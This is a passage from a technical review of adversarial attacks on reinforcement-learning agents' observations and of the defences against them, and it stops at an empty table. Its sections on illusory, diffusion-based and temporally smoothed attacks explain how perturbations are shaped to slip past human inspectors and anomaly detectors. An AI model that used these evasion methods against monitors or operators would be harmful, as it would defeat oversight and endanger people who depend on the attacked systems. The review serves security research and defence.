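A busy background makes noise harder to see, an effect called masking. Legge and Foley measured it by adding a faint striped pattern to a stronger one and asking viewers to detect the addition. When both patterns had 2 cycles per degree and the background pattern's contrast was 51 per cent, the added stripes needed a contrast of about 4.9 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent on a plain background. Making the background stripes half as wide lowered this to about 2.5 per cent, and making them twice as wide lowered it to about 1.6 per cent (all calculated from the researchers' fitted curve). Texture therefore hides noise best when the two are similarly fine. Very faint background patterns instead made the added stripes easier to detect.

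*A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* includes a demonstration with patches of random noise instead of stripes. As the background noise gets stronger, the added patch appears to lose contrast. Grass, gravel or fur in a photograph can hide a perturbation in this way.

Most of a Pong frame is a single flat shade, with nothing to mask the noise. It resembles the plain backgrounds on which vision scientists measure the lowest detection thresholds. The frame also has no camera grain, so a viewer has no ordinary explanation for speckle. Edges around the paddles and ball may hide some of the noise, but an l-infinity perturbation can also cover much of the empty area.

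The same change can be easier to see on a darker background, because contrast is relative to the background. By the formula above, a change of 2.55 levels has a contrast of about 2.8 per cent on a light background of level 200, but 6.2 per cent on a darker one of level 90. This pattern does not hold near black, because people need more contrast in dim light, as Campbell and Robson found when they lowered the luminance of their screen by a factor of 10,000. Raising a black pixel by 2.55 levels also adds only about 0.004 per cent of the screen's full brightness, which reflections in a lit room could easily hide.

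This might help an attacker in Space Invaders, which has a mostly black background, but the perturbations that worked were much larger. Raising a black pixel by 12 levels adds about 0.1 per cent of full brightness, which someone might see in a dark room. The 76 levels allowed in the delayed attack add about 7 per cent, and no plausible lighting would hide that if it stayed on the screen.

### Noise that changes from frame to frame

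A printed frame cannot show what a perturbation looks like in motion. Most attacks compute a new perturbation for every observation, so the noise changes as the game runs. If an agent acts 15 times a second and the attack alternately raises and lowers a pixel's value, that pixel flickers at 7.5 cycles per second. A universal perturbation stays the same, so the viewer sees a fixed pattern with the ball moving across it.

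The effects of a pattern's fineness and flicker on its visibility have to be considered together, because they cannot be calculated separately and then multiplied. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combines measurements from 18 studies into a model of the smallest contrast people can detect. The model accounts for the pattern's fineness, flicker rate, colour and area, the luminance of the background, and the distance from the point where the person is looking. *Sex & vision I* also measures sensitivity over combinations of fineness and flicker. A perturbation that is invisible in a still image may therefore be visible in a video, or the other way round.

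The delayed attack alters only one frame. At 60 frames a second, the change is on the screen for about 17 milliseconds. Legge and Foley showed each of their patterns for 200 milliseconds, so their thresholds do not apply to such a short flash. A player following the ball may also miss changes elsewhere on the screen. Still, a flash of up to 76 levels on a plain background is unlikely to go unseen.

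Pong viewers also have something to compare the altered frame with. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, people could return to the original photograph at any time. An inspector usually can't do that, but Pong's background never changes, so a viewer who was watching before the attack began has already seen what a clean frame looks like.

### Whether anyone is looking

All of this assumes that a person sees the altered frame. Sen and colleagues call this person an inspector, who checks inputs before they reach the network. Many systems have no such inspector. An Atari agent receives small grey frames, while a person watching the game normally sees the full-size colour picture. If the attacker alters only the agent's copy, the picture on the screen does not change, however large the perturbation is. In Inkawhich and colleagues' vehicle example, the altered images go straight to a server, and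 nobody has to look at them.

Some agents, such as the traffic controller and the indoor robot described earlier, do not receive pictures. A limit on grey levels does not apply to their inputs, although an operator might still notice an impossible queue or a jump in a sensor reading.

An attacker has less reason to keep the perturbation faint when nobody views the input. Huang and colleagues suggest an l1 attack when the change does not have to be imperceptible, because strongly altering a few pixels lowered the return most for the same ε. People are then more likely to notice the agent's behaviour, such as a paddle moving away from the ball, than the pixels that caused it.

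## Testing whether a perturbation is hidden

People looking at a screen can miss a perturbation that an automatic detector catches, or easily see one that the detector misses. Researchers can therefore ask people whether something looks wrong and also run a detector on the agent's observations. Many papers do neither. They report only how much the image changed, or a limit on the norm, and call the perturbation imperceptible.

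### Asking people

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, showed videos to ten graduate students who did not know what the study was about. The students first watched an unattacked example of CartPole and one of Pendulum, in which the agent must balance a pendulum upright. They then watched 42 short clips and marked whether each showed the same system as the example. The Pendulum clips were 100 frames long, and the CartPole clips were only ten frames long.

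Some clips were unattacked, and the rest showed one of three attacks. In the SA-MDP attack, a trained adversary chooses each false observation within a size limit. The MNP (minimum-norm perturbation) attack adds a small perturbation at each step and requires no training. The illusory attack, which the researchers designed themselves, also tries to keep the sequence of observations plausible. The table shows how often the students marked a clip as different from the example:

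| Clips | Pendulum | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Illusory | 37.0% | 27.7% |
| SA-MDP | 96.3% | 66.7% |
| MNP | not applicable | 83.3% |

The students usually recognised the SA-MDP and MNP attacks. They marked illusory clips about as often as unattacked ones, 32.4 per cent of the time compared with 34.2 per cent overall.

The study is too small to show that the illusory attack is unnoticeable. The percentages fit 54 answers per entry, which would mean nine students, not ten. If the answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between illusory and unattacked clips would be about −14 to +11 percentage points (calculated from the percentages). The students also marked a third of the unattacked clips as different, so many of their answers were probably guesses.

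The students were judging whether a pole moved naturally. CartPole and Pendulum agents receive a few numbers, not pictures, so an attack appears in a video as odd movement. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people can see noise in a Pong frame.

Other papers that call their perturbations imperceptible tend to rely on different evidence. He and colleagues write that their l2 limit of 1.5 keeps Atari perturbations invisible, and support this with example frames and image measures. The limit allows an average change of 2.3 grey levels if it covers a stack of four frames, or 4.6 if it covers one (calculated). People can see changes of that size on a plain background if the pattern is broad enough, so the limit alone does not show that the perturbations are invisible.

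### Measures that compare two images

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the clean and altered frames in small windows and averages the results. For each window it combines the mean brightness m, the variance v and the covariance c between the two versions:

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + C₁)(2c + C₂) / [(m₁² + m₂² + C₁)(v₁ + v₂ + C₂)].

The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero and are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for brightness between 0 and 1. Identical images score 1.

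SSIM partly accounts for masking. Suppose an attack adds noise with a standard deviation of 15 grey levels and leaves the mean unchanged. The score falls to 0.21 in a completely flat window, but only to 0.86 in a window whose own texture has a standard deviation of 25.5 grey levels.

Averaging SSIM over the whole frame can hide a small but important change. If an attacker deletes an object two pixels wide and four pixels tall from an 84-by-84-pixel frame, the change affects 80 of the 6,084 possible 7-by-7-pixel windows. Even if SSIM dropped to zero in all 80 windows, the average would still be about 0.99. An attacker could erase the ball in Pong and leave the average almost unchanged.

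Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network trained on photographs and compares the network's internal responses. It weights these responses to match people's judgements of which of two distorted image patches looked closer to an original. Identical images score 0. LPIPS can tolerate changes in pixel positions better than SSIM, but people's judgements of photographs may not apply to flat Atari frames. It also ranks distortions by how different they look and does not identify the point at which a person first notices one.

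The two measures can disagree about which change is larger. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, report both for changes to Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road:

| Change to the frame | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| PGD noise, up to 1 grey level | 0.997 | 0.002 |
| PGD noise, up to 15 grey levels | 0.746 | 0.167 |
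| Rotation by 1 degree | 0.824 | 0.035 |
| Shift by one pixel | 0.605 | 0.074 |

The one-pixel shift is the largest change by SSIM, but by LPIPS it is less than half as large as the stronger noise. LPIPS is probably closer here to what a person would notice, as in the earlier example of a paddle moved by one pixel.

The rotation and shift come from a 2023 paper by Ezgi Korkmaz on attacking agents with ordinary image transformations instead of computed noise. Sun and colleagues tested them on a Freeway agent that uses a diffusion model to clean its input. The rotation changed the agent's action at 27 per cent of steps and the shift at 22 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the stronger PGD noise. The agent still scored about 27 points under either transformation and 29 under the noise, so most of the extra action changes had little effect on its score.

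Neither SSIM nor LPIPS accounts for how large the frame appears on screen or what the previous frame looked like. An attacker can also train the attack to score well on either measure, and a good score then partly reflects that training.

### A measure that compares two sets of images

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) was designed to judge image generators. It passes a set of clean images and a set of altered ones through Inception, an image classifier, and summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the network's responses. The distance is

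‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score means that the two sets have more similar statistics.

FID compares the set of altered frames with the set of originals, not each altered frame with its own original. If an attacker merely shuffled the original frames, the two sets would be identical and the distance would be zero, but the agent would see the wrong situation at almost every step.

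SEBA, the black-box attack that trains a generator from the target's behaviour, scored 62 on this measure in simulated control tasks. The other image attacks that Huang and colleagues tested scored between 78 and 118, although all of them had the same l-infinity budget of 8/255. In the Atari games, SEBA scored 82 and the others scored between 102 and 136.

Removing SEBA's discriminator, the network that tries to recognise altered frames, raised the FID in the control tasks from 62 to 97, so the discriminator makes altered frames statistically more similar to clean ones.

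The comparison shows that SEBA's frames are closer to clean frames than its rivals' are, but it doesn't show that people would fail to notice the change. No FID threshold separates visible differences from invisible ones. Huang and colleagues' tables also omit the FID between two separate sets of clean frames, which would show how low the score can realistically go. If the clean set comes from normal play, part of the score may reflect the unusual positions an attacked agent gets into, such as a walking robot lying on the floor.

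### Frames generated to look natural

Gradient noise covers parts of an image that have nothing to do with the objects in it. Changing the objects themselves can look more natural. For example, to make a handwritten 3 pass as a 2, an attacker could thicken one stroke and thin another instead of adding noise across the image.

Yu and Sun, in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), apply this idea to agents with an attack called advRL-GAN. At each step, the attack

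1. encodes the clean frame as a short list of features,
2. adds a perturbation to those features,
3. uses a generator network to turn the result back into a complete frame, and
4. shows that frame to the target agent and observes the reward.

The attacker is itself a reinforcement-learning agent, whose reward is the negative of the target's. It is also trained with three further losses. One pushes the target towards its worst action, another keeps the altered features close to a standard normal distribution, and the third limits the l1 norm of the change to the frame. A discriminator also penalises frames that it can distinguish from real ones.

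Yu and Sun train their attack on the target's responses because perturbations computed on a substitute agent do not always transfer. The attacker doesn't need the target's weights or gradients, but does need to know which action the target ranks lowest in each situation. The method avoids the transfer problem by assuming more access than an eavesdropper has.

He and colleagues included advRL-GAN in their comparison and found that its frames could look natural, with high structural similarity, even when the mean squared change was large. In Pong, advRL-GAN lowered a DQN agent's score from 19.8 to −12.4 when it could train on the target.

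### Detectors that inspect single frames

He and colleagues also ran two automatic detectors on 1,000 frames from each attack. EPS-AD estimates how far a frame's statistics are from those of natural samples. Layer Regression (LR) uses the fact that an attack disturbs some layers of a neural network more than others. These are the shares of attacked Pong frames that each detector caught:

| Attack | EPS-AD | LR |
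|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 83% | 77% |
| Timed attack | 69% | 68% |
| PA-AD | 52% | 64% |
| advRL-GAN | 43% | 34% |
| AAT | 45% | 35% |

He and colleagues found that their own attack, AAT, was much harder to detect than the gradient attacks and about as hard to detect as advRL-GAN. In Seaquest and Qbert, the detectors caught between 39 and 47 per cent of its frames. They conclude that AAT can effectively evade detection.

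That conclusion depends on how often the detectors flag clean frames, which the detection rate doesn't measure. A detector that flagged 45 per cent of all frames at random would also catch 45 per cent of attacked ones and be useless. But if a detector flagged only 1 per cent of clean frames, a detection rate of 45 per cent would expose the attack quickly. Over 100 frames, an operator would expect about one false alarm during normal play and 45 alarms during an attack.

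A low detection rate per frame offers limited protection to an attack that alters every frame. If each altered frame had an independent 45 per cent chance of being caught, the chance that five would all go undetected would be about 5 per cent (0.55⁵). Real frames are not independent, and an attack that evades the detector once may do so repeatedly, but the detection rate for a whole episode is still more informative than the rate per frame.

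### Whether each frame follows from the last

A frame can look normal by itself but be impossible given the frame before it. In Pong, for example, the ball cannot be near the left edge at one step and near the right edge at the next, even though either frame could be genuine by itself. A detector that predicts each observation from the previous one and the agent's action can catch this even when the frame shows no sign of noise.

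Franzmeyer and colleagues base their illusory attacks on this kind of consistency. They require the episodes that the agent observes under attack to be about as probable as they would be in normal operation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference. It is the average, over normal episodes, of

ln [probability without the attack / probability with the attack].

The attacker minimises the agent's return while keeping this average at or below a chosen limit, ε. If the average is zero, the two kinds of episode have the same distribution, so no detector that sees only the agent's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

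The paper illustrates the idea with a task that has two starting states, A with a probability of 1/3 and B with a probability of 2/3. The agent must choose an action that suits the state. An ordinary attack always shows the wrong state, so the agent sees A two-thirds of the time and can detect the attack from the changed frequency. An illusory attack always shows B when the state is A, and shows A half the time when the state is B. The agent then sees A exactly a third of the time, as normal, but is misled in two-thirds of the episodes. The illusory attack stays hidden but does less damage. The average return is 1 without an attack, 0 under the ordinary attack and 1/6 under the illusory one.

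In CartPole, the equivalent attack reverses the signs of the first observation, so a pole leaning left appears to lean right. The attacker then ignores the real pole and simulates how the false one would respond to the agent's actions. The agent balances the false pole while the real one falls. These perturbations can be very large, but the observations obey the normal laws of motion throughout.

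A sequence this consistent requires a simulator of the environment and the freedom to replace the whole observation. The researchers also trained a less strict version that stays within a size limit. It penalises the squared difference between the observation the agent receives and the one that normal motion would produce from the previous observation and action.

They tested the attacks against a detector that learns normal motion from unattacked episodes and gives each new step an anomaly score. A cumulative-sum rule adds up the scores and raises an alarm once the total is high enough. Many slightly odd steps can therefore count as much as one very odd step. They set the detector to flag 3 per cent of normal episodes. Each entry below shows the agent's average return and, in brackets, the share of episodes flagged. The SA-MDP and trained illusory attacks had a budget of 0.2.

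| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | Illusory, trained | Illusory, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −761 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |

The detector caught nearly every SA-MDP attack but flagged the illusory attacks about as often as normal play, or less often. In CartPole, the trained illusory attack did almost as much damage as the SA-MDP attack. In Hopper, the simulated version stayed hidden but lowered the return by only about 30 per cent.

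The size of a perturbation did not determine whether the detector caught it. At a smaller budget of 0.05, the detector flagged 87 per cent of MNP attacks in CartPole, even though the agent earned 485 of 500 points. The simulated illusory attack was not held to such a tight limit, yet it went undetected.

The researchers had tuned the trained attack to this detector's sensitivity in each task, so another detector might do better. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3 per cent of normal episodes but no attacked ones, so the attacked motion may be unusually regular, and a detector could look for that. The tests also assume that the detector has only the agent's observations, whereas a person watching the real cart would see the pole fall.

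### Changing what the frame shows

An attacker can easily reverse the signs of four numbers, but has to generate a plausible false sequence of camera images. Sun and colleagues do this in their SHIFT attack with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little at a time to produce an image. They train the model to generate the next frame from the previous four frames and actions.

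The model alone would produce something close to the true next frame, so SHIFT steers it. At every denoising step, the attacker shifts the unfinished image in the direction that lowers Q(s, π(s̃)), the value in the true situation s of the action π(s̃) that the agent would take on seeing the false frame s̃. A second correction keeps the image realistic by reducing the error of an autoencoder, a network that has learned to compress and rebuild genuine frames.

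Sun and colleagues illustrate the result with a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. One version of the attack, SHIFT-O, generates each frame from the true history and can remove the pedestrian while leaving the rest of the street in place. The other, SHIFT-I, generates each frame from the false history the agent has already seen, and can show the car past the crossing before the car has reached it.

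Both need access to the target's policy and Q-values, so these are white-box results. The table compares them with PGD noise on the Freeway agent that cleans its input:

| Attack | Average return | Steps with a changed action | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 grey level | 30.0 | 3.5% | 0.997 | 0.0018 |
| PGD, 15 grey levels | 29.0 | 3.2% | 0.746 | 0.1669 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 0.999 | 0.0008 |
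| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 0.990 | 0.0175 |

By both image measures, SHIFT-O changed the frame less than noise of one grey level did, yet it reduced the return far more. It probably did so by changing a small area that mattered to the agent. The high SSIM shows that most of the frame stayed the same, but a viewer following a particular car could still see it disappear.

SHIFT also had the lowest autoencoder error, about 1.0 compared with 3.5 for the weakest noise. Since the attack uses the same kind of error to correct its images, this is weaker evidence of realism than an independent test would be.

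The measure of consistency over time separates the attacks less clearly. Sun and colleagues use the Wasserstein-1 distance between consecutive false frames, which measures how far brightness would have to move to turn one frame into the next. In thousandths, the distance was 0.89 for SHIFT-O, 0.84 for SHIFT-I and 0.81 for the weakest PGD noise, with standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.3. The distance is also low whenever frames barely change, so a frozen picture would score a perfect zero even though it would be an obvious fault in a moving game.

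The two versions of SHIFT are vulnerable to different checks. SHIFT-O can make an object vanish abruptly, which a detector with a good model of the scene could notice. SHIFT-I keeps its false frames consistent with each other, but a single true frame can expose them. Sun and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between changing the meaning of a frame, keeping it consistent with earlier frames and keeping it close to reality. They find that existing attacks do at most two of these well.

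SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I were also tested with attacks on only a quarter of the steps. In the shooting game Doom, a DQN agent averaged 75 points without an attack, 55 under SHIFT-O and −326 under SHIFT-I. But between attacks, SHIFT-I keeps generating false frames to keep the sequence consistent, and only stops steering them towards bad actions. A detector therefore still has false frames to examine at the other steps.

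### Agents that remember earlier frames

Agents with a world model carry a summary of past observations from step to step. In *CIVA* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that this summary dilutes isolated noise. If so, attacks that perturb each frame separately would struggle, because their perturbations vary too much to push the agent in one direction for long.

A comparison with the SEBA experiments fits this argument. An attack that changes the current action as much as possible lowered an ordinary visual agent's return in Walker Walk from 944 to 150, with a budget of 8/255. With three times the budget, the same type of attack lowered the return of DreamerV3, an agent with a world model, only from 952 to 935. Wang and colleagues began their attack after 200 of 1,000 steps, and the agents and image sizes differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

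To prepare a CIVA attack, the attacker computes 600 perturbations that lower the future reward estimated by the target's critic. The attacker then uses singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of data, to extract 32 shared patterns. Each later perturbation is a mixture of these patterns, so the attacker adjusts 32 numbers per frame instead of 12,288 pixel values.

To prevent flicker, the attacker combines three-quarters of the previous mixture with one quarter of the best new one. If the best amount of a pattern jumps from 0 to 8 and stays there, the attacker uses 2 at the first step and 3.5 at the next.

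The results are averaged over five episodes per attack, and every attack had a budget of 24/255. "Change" is how much the perturbation at each pixel differs, on average, from one frame to the next, apparently in grey levels.

| Attack | Walker return | Walker change | Walker SSIM | Pong return | Pong change | Pong SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | – | 1.00 | 21 | – | 1.00 |
| Largest action change | 935 | 9.1 | 0.75 | 7 | 4.4 | 0.86 |
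| Universal pattern | 731 | 0 | 0.66 | 18 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Illusory | 795 | 11.0 | 0.45 | 16 | 9.6 | 0.60 |
| CIVA | 704 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

CIVA reduced the return most in both tasks, by 26 per cent in Walker Walk and 86 per cent in Pong. The Pong percentage is based on a minimum score of zero, but Pong scores range from −21 to 21. The agent's 18-point loss was 43 per cent of that 42-point range (calculated).

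The perturbation changed very little between frames, but it could still be visible. The universal pattern, which did not change at all, had the lowest SSIM in Pong. A steady pattern avoids flicker, but it also gives a viewer more time to notice it and a detector more frames to find it in. Wang and colleagues chose 24/255 as a compromise because larger perturbations were visually obvious and much smaller ones barely affected the agent. CIVA's SSIM of 0.57 in Pong suggests that this choice favours damage over concealment.

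The researchers also tested the attack in Walker Walk with parts of the method removed. Searching all the pixels separately for each frame gave a much better SSIM of 0.91, but reduced the reward loss from 26 to 13 per cent. Replacing the 32 patterns with random ones reduced the loss to 7 per cent. Without smoothing, the loss rose slightly to 27 per cent, but the perturbation's frame-to-frame change almost tripled.

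The choice of patterns therefore affects the damage far more than the smoothing does. CIVA takes its patterns from the target's own critic. A black-box attacker would need a surrogate whose critic responds to similar patterns, and Wang and colleagues' white-box tests do not show whether a surrogate trained on recordings would meet this requirement.

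## Defences and what they cost

An attack through a surrogate works only if the attacker can record the agent's behaviour and alter its observations, and if the agent then acts badly on the altered observations. A defender can interfere with any of these. Most published defences train the agent to tolerate perturbations, and many of them lower its return even when nobody is attacking.

### Limiting what outsiders can record

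Encrypting the link between a camera and the agent's computer hides the observations from an eavesdropper. Actions are harder to hide, because an onlooker can see a robot turn. Partial secrecy gives limited protection, because in Inkawhich and colleagues' experiments, surrogates trained on frames alone still harmed the agents, though usually less than imitation models did.

Keeping an agent's logs secret is not enough to protect it if attackers can get logs from similar agents. Fan and colleagues found that attackers could use recordings of unprotected controllers against hardened ones for the same task. These attacks caused more safety violations than random noise in 40 of 54 tests.

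An owner who wants to publish recordings could degrade them first. Fan and colleagues tried adding noise to the observations or actions, and mixing in episodes of random play. On DroneCircle, this weakened the attack in 14 of 15 tests, to between 15 and 70 per cent of its former strength. But it also made the recordings much less useful to honest users, as the return of policies trained to imitate them fell from 740 to between −6 and 387. On CarCircle, the attack ranged from 29 per cent weaker to 25 per cent stronger. On DroneRun, the attack caused 2.4 to 25 times as many violations at the two smaller budgets.

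### Randomising the agent's actions

*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* proposes making the agent harder to copy by having it sometimes choose a random action. Behzadan and Hsu would allow only actions that reduce the reward by less than a tolerable amount, Ω_max. They call this constrained randomisation of policy but do not test it.

Their printed pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round. It adds an action a′ to the permitted set if

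Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) ≥ Ω_max,

where a is the best action. Take the earlier Pong example, with Q-values of 0.7 for down, 0.1 for standing still and −0.5 for up, and set Ω_max to 0.7. The printed rule allows "up", which costs 1.2, and rejects standing still, which costs only 0.6. The text asks for the opposite.

The inequality is correct in Piazza and Behzadan's later version, *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)* (2021). An alternative action qualifies if its Q-value is less than ρ below the best action's. The agent takes the best action with probability δ and otherwise picks a qualifying alternative at random. If none qualifies, it takes the best action.

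The expected loss over N steps is at most N(1 − δ)ρ. With δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.02, that is 10 points over 1,000 steps. This limit assumes accurate Q-values, and Piazza and Behzadan caution that the expected loss is not the true loss of performance.

They trained surrogates on recordings of randomised agents playing Breakout, CartPole and Space Invaders. Early in training, these surrogates generally scored lower than surrogates trained on ordinary recordings, so the defence seems to slow imitation more than prevent it. In Breakout, with the settings above, the agent chose an alternative at about 23 per cent of steps (calculated from their counts).

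The experiment measured how well the surrogates played, not whether their perturbations transferred. Randomisation might even help perturbations transfer. An ordinary log doesn't show which decisions were close, but a randomised agent takes an alternative action only when that action's Q-value is close to the best. With a long enough recording, an attacker could learn which actions have small margins and are therefore likely to be easier to flip.

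*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) also suggests more randomness, monitoring for unusual queries, and keeping the training algorithm secret, but tests none of these defences. Monitoring queries cannot reveal an attacker who only observes the agent, and an attacker can fit an imitation model without knowing the target's training algorithm.

### Making recordings misleading

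Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, train several policies that play well separately but badly when averaged. The agent picks one policy at random for each episode. The log doesn't show which one, so a clone learns a mixture of them. Training maximises

R_ensemble − βR_clone,

where R_ensemble is the expected return of the policies and R_clone is the expected return of a perfect clone of their mixture.

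The researchers tested two policies on a 10-by-10 grid, where an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a corner. An optimal policy averaged −9, an agent using the pair averaged −15.27, and a clone trained on a million recorded steps averaged −45.18. The agent using the pair therefore took about 70 per cent longer than the optimal policy, and the clone took about three times as long as that agent.

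This defence protects a policy from being copied and reused, but it may not stop an attack through a surrogate. The attacker's model has to predict the agent's actions but doesn't have to play well. Zhan and colleagues also assume that the clone uses only the current state. A surrogate like Zhao and colleagues', which takes recent observations and actions as input, might be able to infer which policy the agent is using.

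Related work has other aims. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) presents a way to mislead an observer who is trying to infer an agent's rewards, so that a decoy looks more important than the real agent. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) describes a watermark that helps owners recognise stolen policies. According to the paper, distillation might remove the watermark, but the copy would often perform worse and so be worth less. Worse performance would matter little to an attacker who wants only the copy's gradients.

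### Protecting the observation channel

A message authentication code lets the agent's computer check that a frame has not changed on the way from the camera. The camera calculates a short code from the frame and a secret key, then sends it with the frame. The computer repeats the calculation with the same key and rejects the frame if the codes differ. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid code for an altered frame. Including a frame number in the calculation also prevents the attacker from replaying an old frame.

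Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from altering the frames an agent receives. With some ciphers, flipping a bit of the encrypted frame flips the same bit of the decrypted frame, so an attacker can change a frame without being able to read it.

Authentication leaves the policy unchanged, so it does not reduce return in normal operation. If an attacker interferes, the agent must act without the rejected frames. Authentication protects frames only between the camera, where the code is computed, and the check. Authenticating the camera feed would not have stopped Fan and colleagues' attack on a robot, which took place after the check. A code also cannot reveal that a GPS receiver has measured a false signal, or that an opponent is moving in a confusing way.

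### Rounding the observations

Rounding pixels to whole grey levels erases changes smaller than half a level, and a defender can erase larger changes by rounding more coarsely. If the agent uses 16 evenly spaced grey levels instead of 256, neighbouring levels are 17 apart. A pixel at 100 rounds to 102, and the attacker would have to lower it by 7 or raise it by 11 to change the rounded value.

Pixels near a rounding boundary are easier to exploit. A pixel at 110 rounds to 102, but one at 111 rounds to 119, so a change of one level becomes a change of 17. Coarse rounding suits a game with few shades, as long as none lies near a boundary, but it can erase faint objects that the agent needs to see.

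### Training agents to withstand perturbations

The simplest training defence adds random noise to the agent's observations. The agent learns to do well on average under this noise, but the noise may rarely point in the most harmful directions. Inkawhich and colleagues' noise-trained Atari agents, for example, tolerated noise but still lost much of their return to calculated perturbations.

Adversarial training uses calculated perturbations instead. If V(π, ν) is the expected return of policy π when attacker ν alters its observations, the objective is

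max over π of [min over ν of V(π, ν)].

Adversarial training strengthens the attacker against the current policy, then improves the policy under that attack. Wu and colleagues point out that it typically takes a lot of computing power.

Regularisation keeps the ordinary training loss and adds a penalty if the agent acts differently on nearby observations. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues' method, SA-PPO, minimises

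L_PPO + κ Σ max D_KL(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

where the sum runs over the observations s in the training data, the maximum is taken over every permitted alteration ŝ, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of action probabilities.

The version for value-based agents, SA-DQN, penalises the network when a perturbation can bring another action's Q-value too close to that of the preferred action. Suppose the agent prefers "down", and the worst permitted perturbation leaves "down" with a Q-value of 0.5 and standing still with 0.3. If the required margin is 0.5, the penalty pushes the network to widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues used this penalty to train the Pong agent that still scored 21 under PGD with a budget of 1/255.

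Several later methods build on this idea:

- **RADIAL** calculates how far the network's outputs could move under any permitted perturbation. For a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂, changing each input by up to 0.01 can move the output by at most 0.03. Repeating this layer by layer gives limits for the whole network, which RADIAL uses in its penalty.
- **WocaR** estimates the return under the worst attack and trains the agent to raise it, while also penalising changes in behaviour.
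- **BAR** trains against an attacker that changes the action probabilities as much as possible instead of minimising the return. It also includes ordinary training without an attack.

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, developed BAR and compared these methods on simulated robots. They trained 17 PPO agents per method and reported results for the median agent, which they tested with random noise and five stronger attacks. Each entry shows the average return without an attack, followed by the return under the most damaging of the six. Perturbation budgets for these tasks are conventionally set in the l-infinity norm.

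| Training | Hopper, budget 0.075 | Walker2d, 0.05 | HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Ant, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Adversarial | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| SA | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
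| BAR | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Adversarial training reduced the normal return by 32 to 72 per cent. SA reduced it by at most 5 per cent and raised it for two robots, but its agents still lost more than half their return under the strongest attack. BAR was the most robust to attack in all four tasks.

Weak attacks can make an agent look much safer than it is. In Walker2d, the SA agent's average return was normally 4,875. An attack that changed its actions as much as possible lowered this only to 4,833, but PA-AD lowered it to 997. None of the six attacks used a surrogate trained on recordings.

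### The conflict between return and robustness

Li and colleagues argue that robustness and performance without an attack need not conflict in principle, because one policy can be optimal in both cases if no permitted perturbation changes which action is best. That policy can be hard to find. Every vulnerable policy scores badly against the strongest attacker, so training can get stuck at a robust but poor policy because reaching a better one means passing through vulnerable ones. In a problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended up at a poor solution. BAR's weaker attacker is meant to help training get past these low-scoring policies.

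This argument does not apply to perturbations that make different situations look alike. If an attacker can erase the ball in Pong or draw a false one, the same frame may call for different actions. The conflict is then inherent in the problem, because no policy can always respond correctly.

Whether a defence is worth using also depends on how often attacks happen. For HalfCheetah, adversarial training gives a higher average return than ordinary training only if more than 74 per cent of episodes are attacked. The threshold is 14 per cent for SA and 6 per cent for BAR. These thresholds are calculated from the table and assume that every attack is the most damaging one. But average return is a poor guide if a single failure could injure someone.

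None of the experiments described so far involved an outsider attacking an agent in everyday use. Fan and colleagues attacked a real robot, but it was their own, on an indoor track. Li and colleagues say that strong malicious attacks are comparatively rare in real applications, but give no figures.

### Attacks on defended Pong agents

He et al. tested their transformer attack, AAT, against Pong agents trained with three defences: adversarial training, the SA regulariser, and POTBSG, which treats the agent and attacker as players in a turn-based game and looks for an equilibrium. They also tested cleaning the observations with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and with MimicDiffusion, which rebuilds the frame using a diffusion model.

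These are the DQN agent's average scores with an l2 budget of 1.5:

| Defence | No attack | Fast gradient | PA-AD | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
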